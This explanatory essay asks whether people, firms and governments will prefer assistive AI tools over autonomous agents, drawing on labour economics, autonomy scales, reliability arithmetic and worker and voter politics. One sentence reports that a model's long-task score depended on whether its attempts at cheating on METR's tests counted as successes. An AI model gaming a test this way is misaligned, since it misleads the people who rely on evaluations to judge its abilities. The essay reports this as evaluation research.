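# Whether society will prefer complementary AI tools over autonomous AI systems

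## What separates an assistive tool from an autonomous agent

An assistive AI tool informs, drafts or advises while a person decides and carries the work forward, whereas an autonomous agent plans and carries out a whole task without a person taking part at each step. One view is that, in the coming decades, people, firms and governments will mostly choose assistive tools when they have the choice. A related claim is that AI will raise the value of human work for a long time. Critics of both reply that competition will take the choice away, because those who keep people in the work will lose to those who do not. The dispute draws on labour economics, survey research and an older argument about AI safety, and participants often use the same words for different things.

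Aircraft maintenance is one example. The United States had 161,000 aircraft mechanics and technicians in 2024, with median pay of $79,000, and the job requires specialised training and federal certification. *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) describes hypothetical AI products that an airline might buy for this work. With the "AMT Assistant", a technician in the aircraft bay uploads diagnostic data, photographs and notes. The software recommends tests and procedures, advises on regulations and fills in the paperwork, while the technician weighs the advice and makes the repair. With the "Aviation Maintenance Automator", a worker wears a hard hat fitted with cameras, microphones and thermal sensors, which feed a system that directs every step. The worker needs no certificate, only a grasp of basic tools and a willingness to follow directions. The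 developers' long-term aim is to replace the worker with a dexterous robot.

Until the robot arrives, the work in the hangar would look much the same in both cases. But the person wearing the Automator's hard hat decides nothing, and is there because nobody has yet built a machine that can do the manual work. So a person's presence is a poor test of whether AI is assisting anyone. This also applies to the "human in the loop", a person who must review or approve what an AI system does before it takes effect. That person may be exercising judgment or only pressing a button.

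### Display or execute

The distinction between tool and agent owes its usual form to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who in 2012 published a long critique of the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Karnofsky's example was Google Maps. The program considers several routes, scores each for distance and likely traffic, and shows the best one, which the driver can take, adjust or ignore. Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* quotes the general form, which comes to this:

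- A tool (1) calculates which action A would maximise some parameter P, given the data it has, and (2) displays A to the user, with its likely consequences and the main alternatives.
- An agent (1) calculates which action A would maximise P, given the data it has, and (2) executes A.

The tool and the agent do the same calculation and differ only in step 2. Karnofsky thought that programmers could nearly always choose which version of step 2 to write, since existing software kept calculation separate from execution. He concluded that a tool "ought to be our default picture of how AGI will work". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system with abilities as broad as a human's.

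The observation also weakens Karnofsky's argument, because if a tool and an agent differ by one instruction, anyone who owns a good tool already owns most of an agent. The same coding model can either show a programmer a command or run it, depending on a setting. Gwern goes further and argues that agents will beat tools on both economic value and intelligence. Karnofsky's full text, reposted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, describes how the change from tool to agent might happen gradually. He wrote that a tool that needs more data should propose how to collect it and leave the decision to a person, but that its makers could later let it "skip specific steps of human review" once the process had proved itself. He was writing only about data collection, but the same reasoning applies to any approval that is almost always granted.

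Researchers divide the wide range between displaying and executing into levels. Engineers did so long before modern AI. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale for undersea teleoperation and to the levels now used for self-driving cars. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng et al., 2025) defines five levels for AI agents by the user's role. An operator directs all of the agent's actions. A collaborator plans and works alongside the agent and can take over at any point. A consultant lets the agent lead and provides expertise and preferences when it asks. An approver hears from the agent only when it has failed or reached a step that needs permission. An observer can read the logs and press an emergency stop.

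Partnership here means any arrangement in which a person does or decides a real part of work that AI also does. It clearly covers the operator and the collaborator, and usually the consultant. The approver is a doubtful case, because such users may disengage and give meaningless approvals, which are hardly a real part of the work. Feng and colleagues list preventing this as an open problem. Their scale also separates autonomy from capability, a distinction that *Defining AI Agents* (2026) adopts. A very capable system can stay at the operator's level if its owner keeps it there. If autonomy always rose with capability, every gain in ability would reduce human control, and society would have no choice to make between assistive and autonomous systems.

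AI systems already work with some autonomy. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. By November the company's agents were finishing 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, though they failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of trained models, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. Autonomy is usually measured by the time horizon, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, in human experts' working time, that an agent completes with a given reliability. The horizon has grown fast and become hard to interpret. eWeek's *METR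 Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports that the model's horizon at 50 per cent reliability was 11.3 hours if METR counted its attempts at cheating as failures and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. Agents are much less reliable in everyday use. Figures in Naam (2026), *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, imply that the tasks OpenAI's agents complete 80 per cent of the time inside the company are about twelve minutes long. Agents also lag in judgment. When METR had models design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

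### Licklider's interim

*Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) compared the partnership it proposed between people and computers to that of the fig tree, which cannot reproduce without the insect that pollinates it, and the insect, which cannot eat without the tree. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results, and computers would do the routine work in between. When Licklider recorded his own working hours in 1957, he found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think: looking things up, converting other people's measurements and plotting graphs. If a machine had done all of that instantly, he could have reached nearly seven times as many decisions in a day (1 divided by 0.15).

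Licklider distinguished this partnership between people and computers from "semi-automatic" systems, whose engineers had aimed for full automation and fallen short, leaving operators to do whatever could not feasibly be automated. He was willing to concede the distant future to machines alone, and promised only "a fairly long interim" of joint work. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would be capable of much military thinking by 1980, which left perhaps fifteen years for the partnership. Licklider added that "the 15 may be 10 or 500", a range that covers most of the present disagreement about how long such partnership will last.

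### Complements and substitutes

How long the interim lasts, and who gains from it, is largely a question for economics. Automation is the transfer of a task from a person to a machine; full automation transfers every task in a job. Augmentation is the use of AI to make a person who stays in the task more capable. Both words describe how the work gets done, and neither settles what the work is worth. For that, economists ask whether AI is a complement to labour or a substitute for it. Let *Y* be output, *L* hours of human labour and *A* the amount of AI in use. One more hour of labour adds ∂*Y*/∂*L* to output, and the question is whether that addition grows or shrinks as *A* increases:

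$$\frac{\partial^2 Y}{\partial L\,\partial A} > 0 \ \text{(complement)} \qquad \frac{\partial^2 Y}{\partial L\,\partial A} < 0 \ \text{(substitute)}$$

A hypothetical hangar has ten technicians and earns $200 for each inspection. The question is how much an eleventh technician would bring in. At the median pay above, that technician costs roughly $300 a working day. The other figures are invented.

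| | Inspections a day with 10 technicians | With 11 | Value of the eleventh technician's day |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 20 | 21.5 | $300 |
| AI that advises technicians | 30 | 32.5 | $500 |
| AI that does most inspections itself | 40 | 40.5 | $100 |

Both kinds of AI raise output per technician, and the kind that does the inspections itself raises it more. But that kind also cuts the value of an additional technician's day to a third of what it was. Average output per worker, which firms like to announce, is therefore a bad guide to how AI affects workers. Hiring depends on how much the next worker adds, and in a competitive market pay does too.

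The sign is negative because a third input is scarce. If output depended only on labour and AI, if doubling both doubled output, and if each extra hour of labour added less than the one before, the two could never be substitutes in this sense, because more AI would always make labour relatively scarcer and so make an hour of it more valuable. In the hangar, the scarce input is aircraft, because the machine gets to most of them first. The result also assumes a fixed technology. A system that takes over tasks it could not do before changes how output depends on labour, and the value of labour can then fall even when there are plenty of aircraft.

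Automating part of a job may still complement the rest of it, and whoever does the rest gains for as long as machines don't take that over too. Suppose each repair takes an hour of diagnosis and an hour of manual work, so a technician completes four in an eight-hour day. If AI takes over the diagnosis, the technician completes eight. Something like this happened in the British cotton industry, where the spinning jenny and the water frame made yarn cheap, which raised the demand for weavers. But according to Acemoglu and colleagues, factories then took over the weaving as well, and weavers' earnings fell by two-thirds in the early decades of the nineteenth century.

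A tool can also make every worker more productive and still reduce the number employed. A hundred technicians who each inspect two aircraft a day complete 200 inspections. If an assistant raises the rate to three each, and airlines respond to lower prices by ordering 240 inspections a day, 80 technicians can do the work. Keeping all hundred employed would take 300 inspections a day, and an airline is unlikely to inspect its fleet 50% more often because inspections have become cheaper. In other trades, demand may well grow that much.

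A tool can also raise workers' output and still lower their pay. Acemoglu and two colleagues, who sort technologies into five types by such effects, point out that if the price of installing cable falls faster than output rises, installers earn less, however good their equipment. Ride-hailing apps removed the need to know the streets, which opened the trade to almost anyone with a car. Between 2000 and 2018 the number of taxi drivers and chauffeurs in the United States rose by around 60 per cent while their earnings fell relative to the average, and the apps probably account for both. For this reason the economists reserve the term "pro-worker AI" for AI that makes human skills and expertise more valuable, which is a harder standard to meet than creating jobs or raising output.

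### Wanting, choosing and lasting

"Society will prefer partnership" can mean that people say they want it, that they choose it, or that it survives. Airline passengers might tell a pollster that they want a certified mechanic to inspect the aircraft, which is a stated preference. They might then book the cheapest seat without asking who inspected anything, which is a revealed preference, meaning one shown by what people buy, use and vote for. Neither kind is a complete guide to what people want. A passenger cannot buy a human inspection that no airline advertises, and a worker may use AI because the employer requires it. Some people who use AI also expect it to hurt their prospects. In a 2024 survey that Acemoglu and colleagues cite, 42 per cent of American workers who used AI at work expected it to reduce their future job opportunities, compared with 30 per cent of those who did not use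 it.

The airline has the most say in whether to replace its technicians, but it does not bear all the consequences. If a town loses its best-paid jobs as a result, the harm falls on others. Economists call this an externality, and an airline that considers only its own accounts will ignore it. Governments also make choices when they certify mechanics or decide whether a machine may sign off a repair.

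Competition then puts pressure on these choices. An airline may keep its technicians out of conviction, and its passengers may approve. But if a rival uses robots, flies just as safely and charges less, the airline has to find customers who will pay more, persuade a regulator to impose the same rule on both companies, or switch to robots too. In 2012, some people argued to Karnofsky that developers would build agents to outrace other teams. He answered that the world would then need security measures to stop them, which relies on enforcement where preference fails.

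## The case that people, firms and governments will choose partnership

The best version of this claim is that customers, workers, voters, firms and governments each have their own reasons to keep people involved in the work, and that these reasons will often outweigh the savings from leaving people out. It does not require anyone to give up money on principle. Only some of the reasons weaken as AI improves.

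### What customers pay for

Some customers value being served by a person. Adam Ozimek, chief economist of the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington think tank, makes this case in EIG's *AI and the Economics of the Human Touch* (2026) by looking at jobs that could have been automated long ago. The player piano dates from 1895, but hotels and bars still hire pianists. In 2013, 125 Chili's restaurants introduced tablets that let diners order and pay, and thousands of restaurants have added them since, yet the United States still has 1.9 million waiters. Olive Garden diners can order and pay on a tablet, but a waiter still comes to the table.

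Ozimek also counts over 200,000 working musicians and composers, more than at any time since 1850. One reader replied that the population has grown much faster, leaving about half as many musicians per head as in 1900. Ozimek accepts that people sometimes put price or quality ahead of the human touch: the musicians who accompanied silent films lost their jobs, and factories make most furniture.

Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, calls the part of the economy where the human is part of the product the "relational sector". His main example in *What will be scarce?* (2026) is Starbucks. By his account, the company spent years automating its coffee-making and running its cafes with fewer staff, then decided that this had been a mistake and began hiring more baristas per store. Starbucks has since said, in a statement to which it referred Fortune (2026),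 that it will expand AI where the technology helps staff with their craft, their connection with customers and the rhythm of the coffeehouse, and drop it elsewhere. That rule protects baristas much more than payroll staff, whom customers never meet.

Imas also ran an experiment with Graelin Mandel in which people bid for art prints. They found that being the only copy added 44 per cent to the value of a print made by a person, but 21 per cent to the value of one made by AI. Bidders seemed to regard anything made by AI as reproducible, however few copies existed.

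Customers may well insist on dealing with a person but care little about who decides, though, so wanting a person present is not quite the same as wanting partnership. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in June 2026, Imas described a doctor's job in which software does everything except deliver the diagnosis and support the patient. If patients will pay extra for a doctor to do those two things, Imas counts the job as relational. The doctor keeps the job and does a real part of the work, but has no say in the diagnosis. Nobody knows how many jobs are like this, and Imas told Patel that economists lack the data. He would collect it by asking customers what they would pay for a service that machines provide entirely, and then for the same service with a person doing one of the tasks.

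### Workers and voters

Workers care about control as well as employment. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the AFL-CIO, a federation of 63 American unions with nearly 15 million members, calls on employers to use AI to augment jobs, negotiate with staff before introducing it and have a person review automated decisions. It also wants workers to be free to override AI on their professional judgment without retaliation, especially where safety or life is at stake. In a speech reported in the National Press Club's *AFL-CIO's Shuler says AI will be labor's next big battleground* (2026), the federation's president, Liz Shuler, gave an example of what happens without these protections: Las Vegas bartenders had lost their jobs to AI programs that could not tell when a guest had drunk too much.

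Shuler said that unions would use bargaining and strikes for as long as Congress did nothing. Those tactics give workers a way to act on their preference, but only where their union is strong enough. Elsewhere, an employee who dislikes the new system can complain or leave.

Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, predicts in Free Systems' *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* (2026) that a populist backlash will begin if unemployment rises by at least two percentage points and the public blames AI. Recent estimates suggest that each extra point of unemployment lowers the vote share of the president's party by about one point. If unemployment rose two points before the 2028 election, the Republicans could therefore lose about two points of the vote, which would have been enough to defeat Donald Trump in 2024. Rising unemployment also affects the votes of many people who keep their jobs,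 because people judge the economy by what happens to neighbours and others like them. Hall expects voters to demand moratoria on AI in particular sectors, a requirement that workers consent to automation, and far higher taxes than AI companies have proposed.

Hall calls the two-point threshold arbitrary. The estimates behind it also come mostly from periods when jobs and growth fell together, whereas the AI industry predicts mass unemployment during a boom. Writing in May 2026, Hall saw anxiety among voters but no backlash. Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, gives a reason to expect one eventually. In *AI & Jobs: Politics without Policy*, he argues that job loss is better suited than any other AI risk to enter mainstream politics, because voters already understand it and places such as Appalachia have still not recovered from earlier losses. But in *AI & Jobs: Enter Populism?*, he warns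 that few of the measures politicians could offer would work.

Voters can oppose mass layoffs without supporting assistive tools. Some might accept a generous income in place of work, and a moratorium on AI in accountancy would block assistive tools as well as autonomous agents. In this account, the backlash also comes only after employers have laid off the workers.

### What firms stand to lose

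A firm that leaves the work to an autonomous agent also has to answer for the agent's mistakes. In early 2025, Axios' *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now* reported several companies' reasons for keeping people involved. George Lee of Goldman Sachs said that the bank used human "checkers", particularly for sensitive work, because AI is probabilistic and can be right many times and then wrong. Allan Thygesen, chief executive of the contract-signing software company Docusign, wanted checkpoints for human judgment that would preserve the gains in efficiency. Companies tend to say such things when the public is worried about AI, and some of them sell it. Their statements are therefore weak evidence of what they will do, though the reasoning behind them is sound.

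A firm gains from checking an agent's work when

$$p \times c \times L > w$$

where *p* is the chance of a serious mistake in one piece of work, *c* is the share of such mistakes that a reviewer catches, *L* is the loss from each and *w* is the cost of the review. Suppose a firm handles 10,000 contracts a year, its agent makes a serious mistake in one out of 5,000, and each mistake costs $500,000 in damages and lost customers. The mistakes cost $1 million a year. Reviewers who catch 80 per cent of them save the firm $800,000, and at $20 a contract they cost $200,000, so the firm keeps them.

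If the agent becomes ten times as reliable, the reviewers save $80,000 and still cost $200,000. They may also catch a smaller share of mistakes, since people who rarely find one stop looking. A tougher liability rule could make the reviewers worth their cost again. The AFL-CIO wants significant financial penalties for companies whose AI harms workers or the public, and in this example the reviewers would pay for themselves once each mistake cost the firm more than $1.25 million. Rare, serious failures can therefore justify a human check for a long time in aviation or medicine, where *L* is enormous, but perhaps only briefly in customer service.

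Staff also know things that nobody has written down, such as which supplier is always late or what a client means by "urgent". General-purpose models lack this knowledge, and there is some commercial interest in filling the gap. According to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026), Murati's AI company released its first model in July 2026 on the bet that businesses care less about having the smartest general model than one they can customize. But a model that learns what staff know could also help the firm manage without them, so this knowledge protects workers only while it stays in their heads or in a system they control.

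Jobs also involve more than the task that AI does best. In *A Better Way to Think About AI*, published in The Atlantic, David Autor and James Manyika give the example of radiology. Developers built one radiological AI to automate a task, but radiologists do much more than that task, and Autor and Manyika expect future tools to work with them. They qualify their claim that the full job defies automation with "at present".

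### What governments need from workers

Mass unemployment reduces a government's tax revenue and raises its spending on support for people without work. It may also lead voters to remove the government at the next election. A finance ministry has to take these effects into account, although a single firm can ignore them when it replaces its staff.

Governments now have a strong tax motive to keep people employed, but it could weaken if they can raise enough money from machines instead. According to Hall, OpenAI has proposed a robot tax and Anthropic has floated taxes on computing power. *The Intelligence Curse*, an essay by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, compares a state funded this way to one that lives off oil. It argues that once powerful actors have AI that can do everything, "they will lose their incentives to invest in people".

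The need for public consent may be a longer-lasting reason to keep people involved, especially in decisions about life, liberty and force. In Transformer's *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?*, the economist Daniel Susskind separates jobs in which people might prefer a human, such as teaching, from those in which they may feel morally obliged to keep one, such as medicine and politics. He accepts that both limits could move as AI improves. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar distinction in remarks quoted by Axios. He said he had never heard anyone argue that AI should decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, or that it should be kept from intercepting incoming missiles, when there may be no time to ask a person. He placed the hard cases between these two, such as a plane on its way to bomb South Korea.

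Governments can also choose partnership as employers and buyers of software. The AFL-CIO wants public agencies to negotiate with their workers before adopting any AI tool that affects their work, and to draw on those workers' experience to judge which tools work well. An agency can move slowly without a competitor putting it out of business, though it still has to stay within its budget.

### A market for staying employed

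Luke Drago does not think that partnership has to wait for governments. Drago, in *Technocalvinism* (2025), was replying to Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy and regards that outcome as inevitable. Drago has a commercial interest in the answer, as the co-founder of Workshop Labs, which builds AI models aligned to individual people. The market part of the argument goes like this:

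1. Automation threatens people's incomes, so they will pay for tools that keep them competitive. Drago calls this a "countermarket", a market that one product creates for its remedy, as McDonald's helps to sell Ozempic.
2. There are many more individuals who want such tools than enterprises that want to automate their staff, even if each sale to an enterprise earns more.
3. More customers with more varied uses give developers faster feedback. Enterprises prefer fixed cycles and predictable products, which slows the companies that sell automation to them.
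4. Faster feedback and higher volume bring costs down, as they did for solar power, which was once too expensive to compete with fossil fuels.
5. Assistive tools can therefore keep people competitive for a long time.

*New AI Startup Humans& Raises $480M Seed at $4.8B Valuation* (Bowden, 2026) reports that Humans&, a three-month-old company that wants to strengthen people's contribution at work rather than replace them, raised $480 million. This shows that investors expect a market for such tools. It is less clear whether workers whose jobs are threatened will spend their own money on them, and many of these workers use whatever software their employer installs.

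The fourth step depends on what economists call a learning curve. In its usual form, the cost of making one unit falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles:

$$C(n) = C(1)\,n^{-b}$$

Here *n* is the number of units made so far, and each doubling of *n* cuts the cost by a fraction 1 − 2^(−b). Suppose the cut is 20 per cent for both assistants and agents, and a job costs three times as much when done by a person with an assistant as when done by an agent. Five doublings for assistants would close the gap if the cost of using agents stayed the same, since 0.8^5 is about a third. But that cost will fall too, so assistants need five *more* doublings than agents get. The example also favours Drago, because it assumes that learning can reduce the whole cost, when part of it is the person's wage.

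Another weakness of the comparison with solar power is that assistants and autonomous agents may run on the same model. Cheaper solar panels don't improve coal plants, but improving an assistant can also improve an agent. Much of what developers learn from millions of individual users would then help those trying to automate work. Drago's best reply is the kind of product that Workshop Labs is developing, a model that learns one person's tacit knowledge and that only that person controls. Such a model would have knowledge that an off-the-shelf agent could not copy.

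Drago's claim about numbers concerns feedback, not spending power, and he concedes that the market would become "much less attractive" if ordinary consumers lost their incomes. He wants work on assistive AI to start now because, if automation reaches enough people first, assistive AI could end up like nuclear energy, once feasible but too expensive compared with the alternatives. He thinks assistive tools might stay competitive forever but does not rely on it, and he accepts that they may not match the cost of automation on every task. As Drago says, subsidies carried solar power through its unprofitable years. The precedent therefore supports public funding at least as much as it supports markets.

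Drago's premise that assistive tools were clearly more useful than agents is now dated. Agents were still unreliable in 2025, but they have improved a great deal since then.

### An adviser that can be overruled

In *Two Models for Agentic AI*, Daron Acemoglu (2025), who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, focuses more on how each kind of AI would affect people than on which kind will sell. He contrasts "AI as adviser", which gives a person tailored recommendations and leaves the decision to them, with "autonomous AI", which decides on the person's behalf. He makes three objections to autonomous AI. People learn and find purpose by making decisions, so they lose some of both when they hand decisions over. An industry that concentrates on autonomous agents will automate more jobs. And agents may bargain in ways that people would not.

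The third objection, and the most original, concerns AI agents that bargain without compromising. Suppose that a component costs $60 to make and is worth $100 to the only company that might buy it. Any price in between leaves both sides better off, and they have $40 to divide. Two people would probably settle near the middle, because most people care about fairness and few will risk losing the whole deal. Now suppose the buyer uses an agent trained never to pay more than $61. The seller can't persuade it to pay more, so the seller takes $1 of profit rather than nothing. If the seller also uses an agent, and that agent will not go below $99, there is no deal and the $40 is lost.

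| | Seller sends a person | Seller sends an agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer sends a person** | Buyer gains $20, seller $20 | Buyer gains $1, seller $39 |
| **Buyer sends an agent** | Buyer gains $39, seller $1 | No deal |

This is the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Acemoglu expects inequality at first, when only some firms have such agents, and constant brinkmanship once everybody has them. In the symmetric equilibrium, where both sides follow the same strategy and neither can gain by changing it, each sends an agent 95 per cent of the time. About nine in ten negotiations collapse, and each side makes roughly $2 on average instead of $20. An AI adviser might recommend the same hard line, but a person would decide whether to take it, and the other side would know that a person can relent.

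The figures are invented, and real firms often have other partners or a reputation to protect. Developers could also train agents to compromise. Still, the example weakens the case that firms will choose advisers voluntarily. A buyer facing a human seller makes $19 more by sending the agent, because the agent cannot relent. Both companies would be better off if neither could use an agent, which is a reason for a rule or shared norm against using them.

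### Will and should

Advocates often shift between predicting that society will choose partnership and recommending that it should, without noticing. In the roundtable *Who Will Actually Thrive in the Hybrid A.I. Human Work Force*, Acemoglu called the idea that agents will do much of the work while people supervise "very unrealistic", and added that if it were realistic it would be "a horrible thing". Better agents are evidence against his prediction, but not against his view that the outcome would be horrible.

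Elsewhere Acemoglu separates what he recommends from what he predicts. In *Will We Squander the AI Opportunity?* (2025), he wrote that AI could complement human abilities but "is developing in a different direction", which is nearly the opposite of predicting partnership. In *AI is not an agent* (2025), Anoush Margaryan, a professor at Copenhagen Business School, recommends, rather than predicts, that AI remain a tool under human control, because machines lack the intentions and self-reflection that make someone an agent. People could agree with this and still buy an autonomous service if it is cheaper. Hall, by contrast, predicts that voters will demand moratoria and punitive taxes, but worries that many of the demands will be bad policy.

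Drago makes both kinds of claim. He describes a "moral mandate" to build assistive AI and one of the largest markets in history for those who succeed. He also mocks Marx and Mechanize for recruiting people to causes they call inevitable, since an inevitable cause needs no recruits. That criticism doesn't apply to Drago, because his essay claims only that there "may be competitive alternatives to full automation", which is much weaker than a forecast that society will choose them.

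## The case for a long period in which AI raises the value of human work

The second argument for partnership is that even firms with no preference for human workers may need them for a long time. Its supporters say that autonomy is hard to achieve and that organisations change slowly, so firms will keep people in the work even if diners don't care about having a waiter and voters don't want a moratorium. Many add that better AI will make the remaining human work more valuable.

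### How reliable an agent has to be

Acemoglu and colleagues argue that a tool that automates a task has to be nearly flawless, because nobody is there to correct it. People would not tolerate, for example, a spreadsheet that makes up values or an AI-powered vending machine that gives away PlayStations to persuasive customers. A tool that assists can be wrong fairly often and still help. It also doesn't need to do the whole job, just as a stethoscope helps a doctor make better diagnoses without making any itself. Because modern AI does not follow fixed rules, the three economists trust it less than an ordinary program to work on its own, but value it more as a collaborator.

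Small error rates add up over a long task. If a task has *n* steps, an agent gets each step right with probability *r*, and nobody corrects its mistakes, the whole task succeeds with probability

$$P = r^n$$

An agent that gets 99 per cent of steps right completes a 50-step task about 61 per cent of the time. If it gets 99.9 per cent of steps right, it succeeds 95 per cent of the time. To succeed 99 per cent of the time, it could make only one mistake in about 5,000 steps. If a reviewer catches and corrects four out of five of the first agent's mistakes, its success rate rises from 61 to 90 per cent, whereas a new model that made half as many mistakes would reach only 78 per cent.

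The formula assumes that each step succeeds or fails independently, which is too simple. An agent may notice a mistake and go back to fix it, or it may misread the request at the start and get every later step wrong.

An AI assistant needs to be right much less often than an autonomous system. Suppose a fault takes an aircraft technician two hours to diagnose, and an assistant suggests a cause that takes ten minutes to test. If half the suggestions are right, the average diagnosis takes 70 minutes, because every case includes the ten-minute test and half still need the full two hours. The assistant saves time on average as long as more than one in twelve of its suggestions is right, but no airline would let an AI system with that record work alone.

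This works because the technician can test a suggestion quickly. A lawyer checking whether AI has missed a clause in a contract may have to read the whole contract, so the assistant saves very little time. A fallible assistant is therefore most useful where answers are easy to check. But AI also improves fastest on many of those tasks, which weakens the argument. Newsroom America reports that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, has driven the gains in coding and mathematics because a program can check the answers. The overlap is only partial, because a program can't do some of the checks a technician can, such as swapping a part and listening to the engine.

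Firms sometimes automate too early. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026) lists seven ways AI changes jobs, including "quality-driven reversion", in which a firm rolls back or redesigns automation because quality or reliability has fallen too low. But a firm that brings staff back for this reason can automate again when a better model comes out.

How soon might that be? Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that the best models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Suppose that the week is the length at which they succeed half the time, and that an agent is equally likely to fail in every hour's worth of work. The length at which it succeeds 99 per cent of the time is then

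$$40 \text{ hours} \times \frac{\ln 0.99}{\ln 0.5} \approx 35 \text{ minutes}$$

Getting from 35 minutes to a week would take about six doublings, or 22 months at the present pace. Cutting the failure rate by another factor of ten, to one task in a thousand, would take about a year more. On these assumptions, the need for near-flawless performance protects week-long tasks from automation for two or three years, much less than the decades some supporters expect.

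Those figures come from benchmarks, whose tasks are tidier than most jobs. Naam calculates that, at 80 per cent reliability, task lengths estimated from benchmarks are 33 times what OpenAI records in its own work and 41 times what Google records in its. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which would add a year and a half if performance at work improved as fast as performance on benchmarks. Naam finds that performance at work is improving more slowly, so the delay could be much longer.

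Judgment is another obstacle. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a test of six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None of the models, including the two that lead Epoch's capabilities index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. In METR's November tests, models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results support Acemoglu and colleagues on what AI can do now. The economists are cautious about how long this will last, describing the core work of teachers, health workers and craft workers as unsuited to full automation "at least at present".

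### What the last human step is worth

The space shuttle Challenger had thousands of components, and it exploded because cold weather made one kind, the seals called O-rings, malfunction. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, built a model of production on the same principle. Each task has a quality *q*, which is the share of the product's full value that remains, on average, after a given worker has done that task. A worker with a *q* of 0.95 might ruin the product one time in twenty, or might take 5 per cent off its value every time. Leaving out capital, output is

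$$Y = B \times q_1 \times q_2 \times \dots \times q_n$$

where *B* is the value of the product if everybody performs perfectly. Quantity cannot replace quality in this model: two mediocre chefs do not add up to a good one. And because the qualities multiply, an improvement in one task is worth more when the other tasks go well. Kremer used this to explain why secretaries at investment banks earn more than secretaries at retail banks. If AI takes the place of the colleagues, the model implies that better AI makes the remaining person's skill more valuable.

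Suppose a consultant's report takes five steps and is worth $1,000 if all five go perfectly, with its value proportional to the quality of each step. AI does four of the steps, each with a quality of 0.90, and the consultant does the fifth. Raising the quality of the consultant's step from 0.8 to 0.9 adds $66 to the report's value. If the AI steps improve to 0.99, the same change adds $96. Better AI therefore makes the same gain in the consultant's skill worth nearly 50% more.

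Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, apply the model to AI and add that a worker's time is limited. When AI takes over some tasks, the worker has more time for the others, which they call the "focus" mechanism. Imagine a lawyer who divides ten hours equally between reviewing documents, at a quality of 0.8, and planning strategy, at 0.7. The result is worth 0.56 of its maximum. If AI takes over the review at the same quality, and the lawyer spends all ten hours on strategy and raises its quality to 0.9, the result is worth 0.72. Even if the AI reviews less well than the lawyer did, at 0.7, the result is worth 0.63 and the client is better off.

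Gans and Goldfarb conclude that workers' income can rise when AI automates part of their job. They also conclude that the usual measures of a job's exposure to AI exaggerate job losses when the job's tasks depend on each other, because these measures add up the risk to each task separately.

But the person keeps this value only while AI does the last step worse. What a firm gains by using a person there, before paying them, is

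$$B \times Q \times (h - m)$$

where *Q* is the combined quality of the other four steps, *h* is the person's quality at the last step and *m* is the quality that AI would achieve at that step. With the same $1,000 report and a person whose quality is 0.9:

| AI quality in each of the first four steps | AI quality in the last step | Gain from using a person for the last step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.50 | $262 |
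| 0.99 | 0.50 | $384 |
| 0.99 | 0.80 | $96 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | $0 |

Better AI in the first four steps can raise *Q* from 0.66 to at most 1, an increase of about half, while better AI in the last step can reduce the gain to nothing. Once the first four steps are nearly perfect, the person's value depends almost entirely on the gap between *h* and *m*. The length of the period therefore depends on how long the last human steps remain hard to automate, and a model's average ability is a poor guide to that. A firm may also replace the person before the gap closes. In the third row, the firm already does better with the machine if the person costs $100 more, although the person is still better at the step.

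Workers may get little warning of this from their pay. As AI gets better at the first four steps, the person doing the last one earns more, perhaps until shortly before AI can do that step too. Gans warns in *The Last Ten Per Cent* that the effect on wages becomes harder to predict once full automation is credible, because the worker contributes more but the firm also has a better alternative to employing them.

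Firms may also give AI a step that people do better, because handoffs between AI and people cost money. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and Immorlica (2026) model work as a sequence of steps, some of which AI carries out in unbroken "chains". Suppose a person can do the middle step of a sequence for $5, while AI would cost $12, including the cost of its mistakes. If handing the work to the person and back costs $4 each way, the human step costs $13, so the firm leaves it to AI. In the data that Demirer and colleagues examined, AI is more likely to carry out a step when it also carries out the neighbouring ones, which fits their model. So a human step is less likely to be automated at the end of a process, or among other human steps, than alone in the middle of an automated process.

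Under these models, the change could also come suddenly. Gans and Goldfarb find that a firm may have to automate several tasks together or none, even while the technology improves smoothly. *Workflows and Automation*, a Stanford working paper, reaches a similar result for a different reason. People often get better at one task by doing a related one, so they keep doing some tasks that a machine could do, to stay good at the ones it can't. Automating the first few tasks in such a group therefore changes output little or not at all, while automating the rest changes it much more. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, an essay in Imas's newsletter, adds that introducing AI into an organisation is expensive, so a firm has more reason to pay for it if the AI can automate a whole job. Jobs made up of only a few tasks are the most exposed. If these models are right, several years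 in which few people lose their jobs would be weak evidence of how many more such years will follow.

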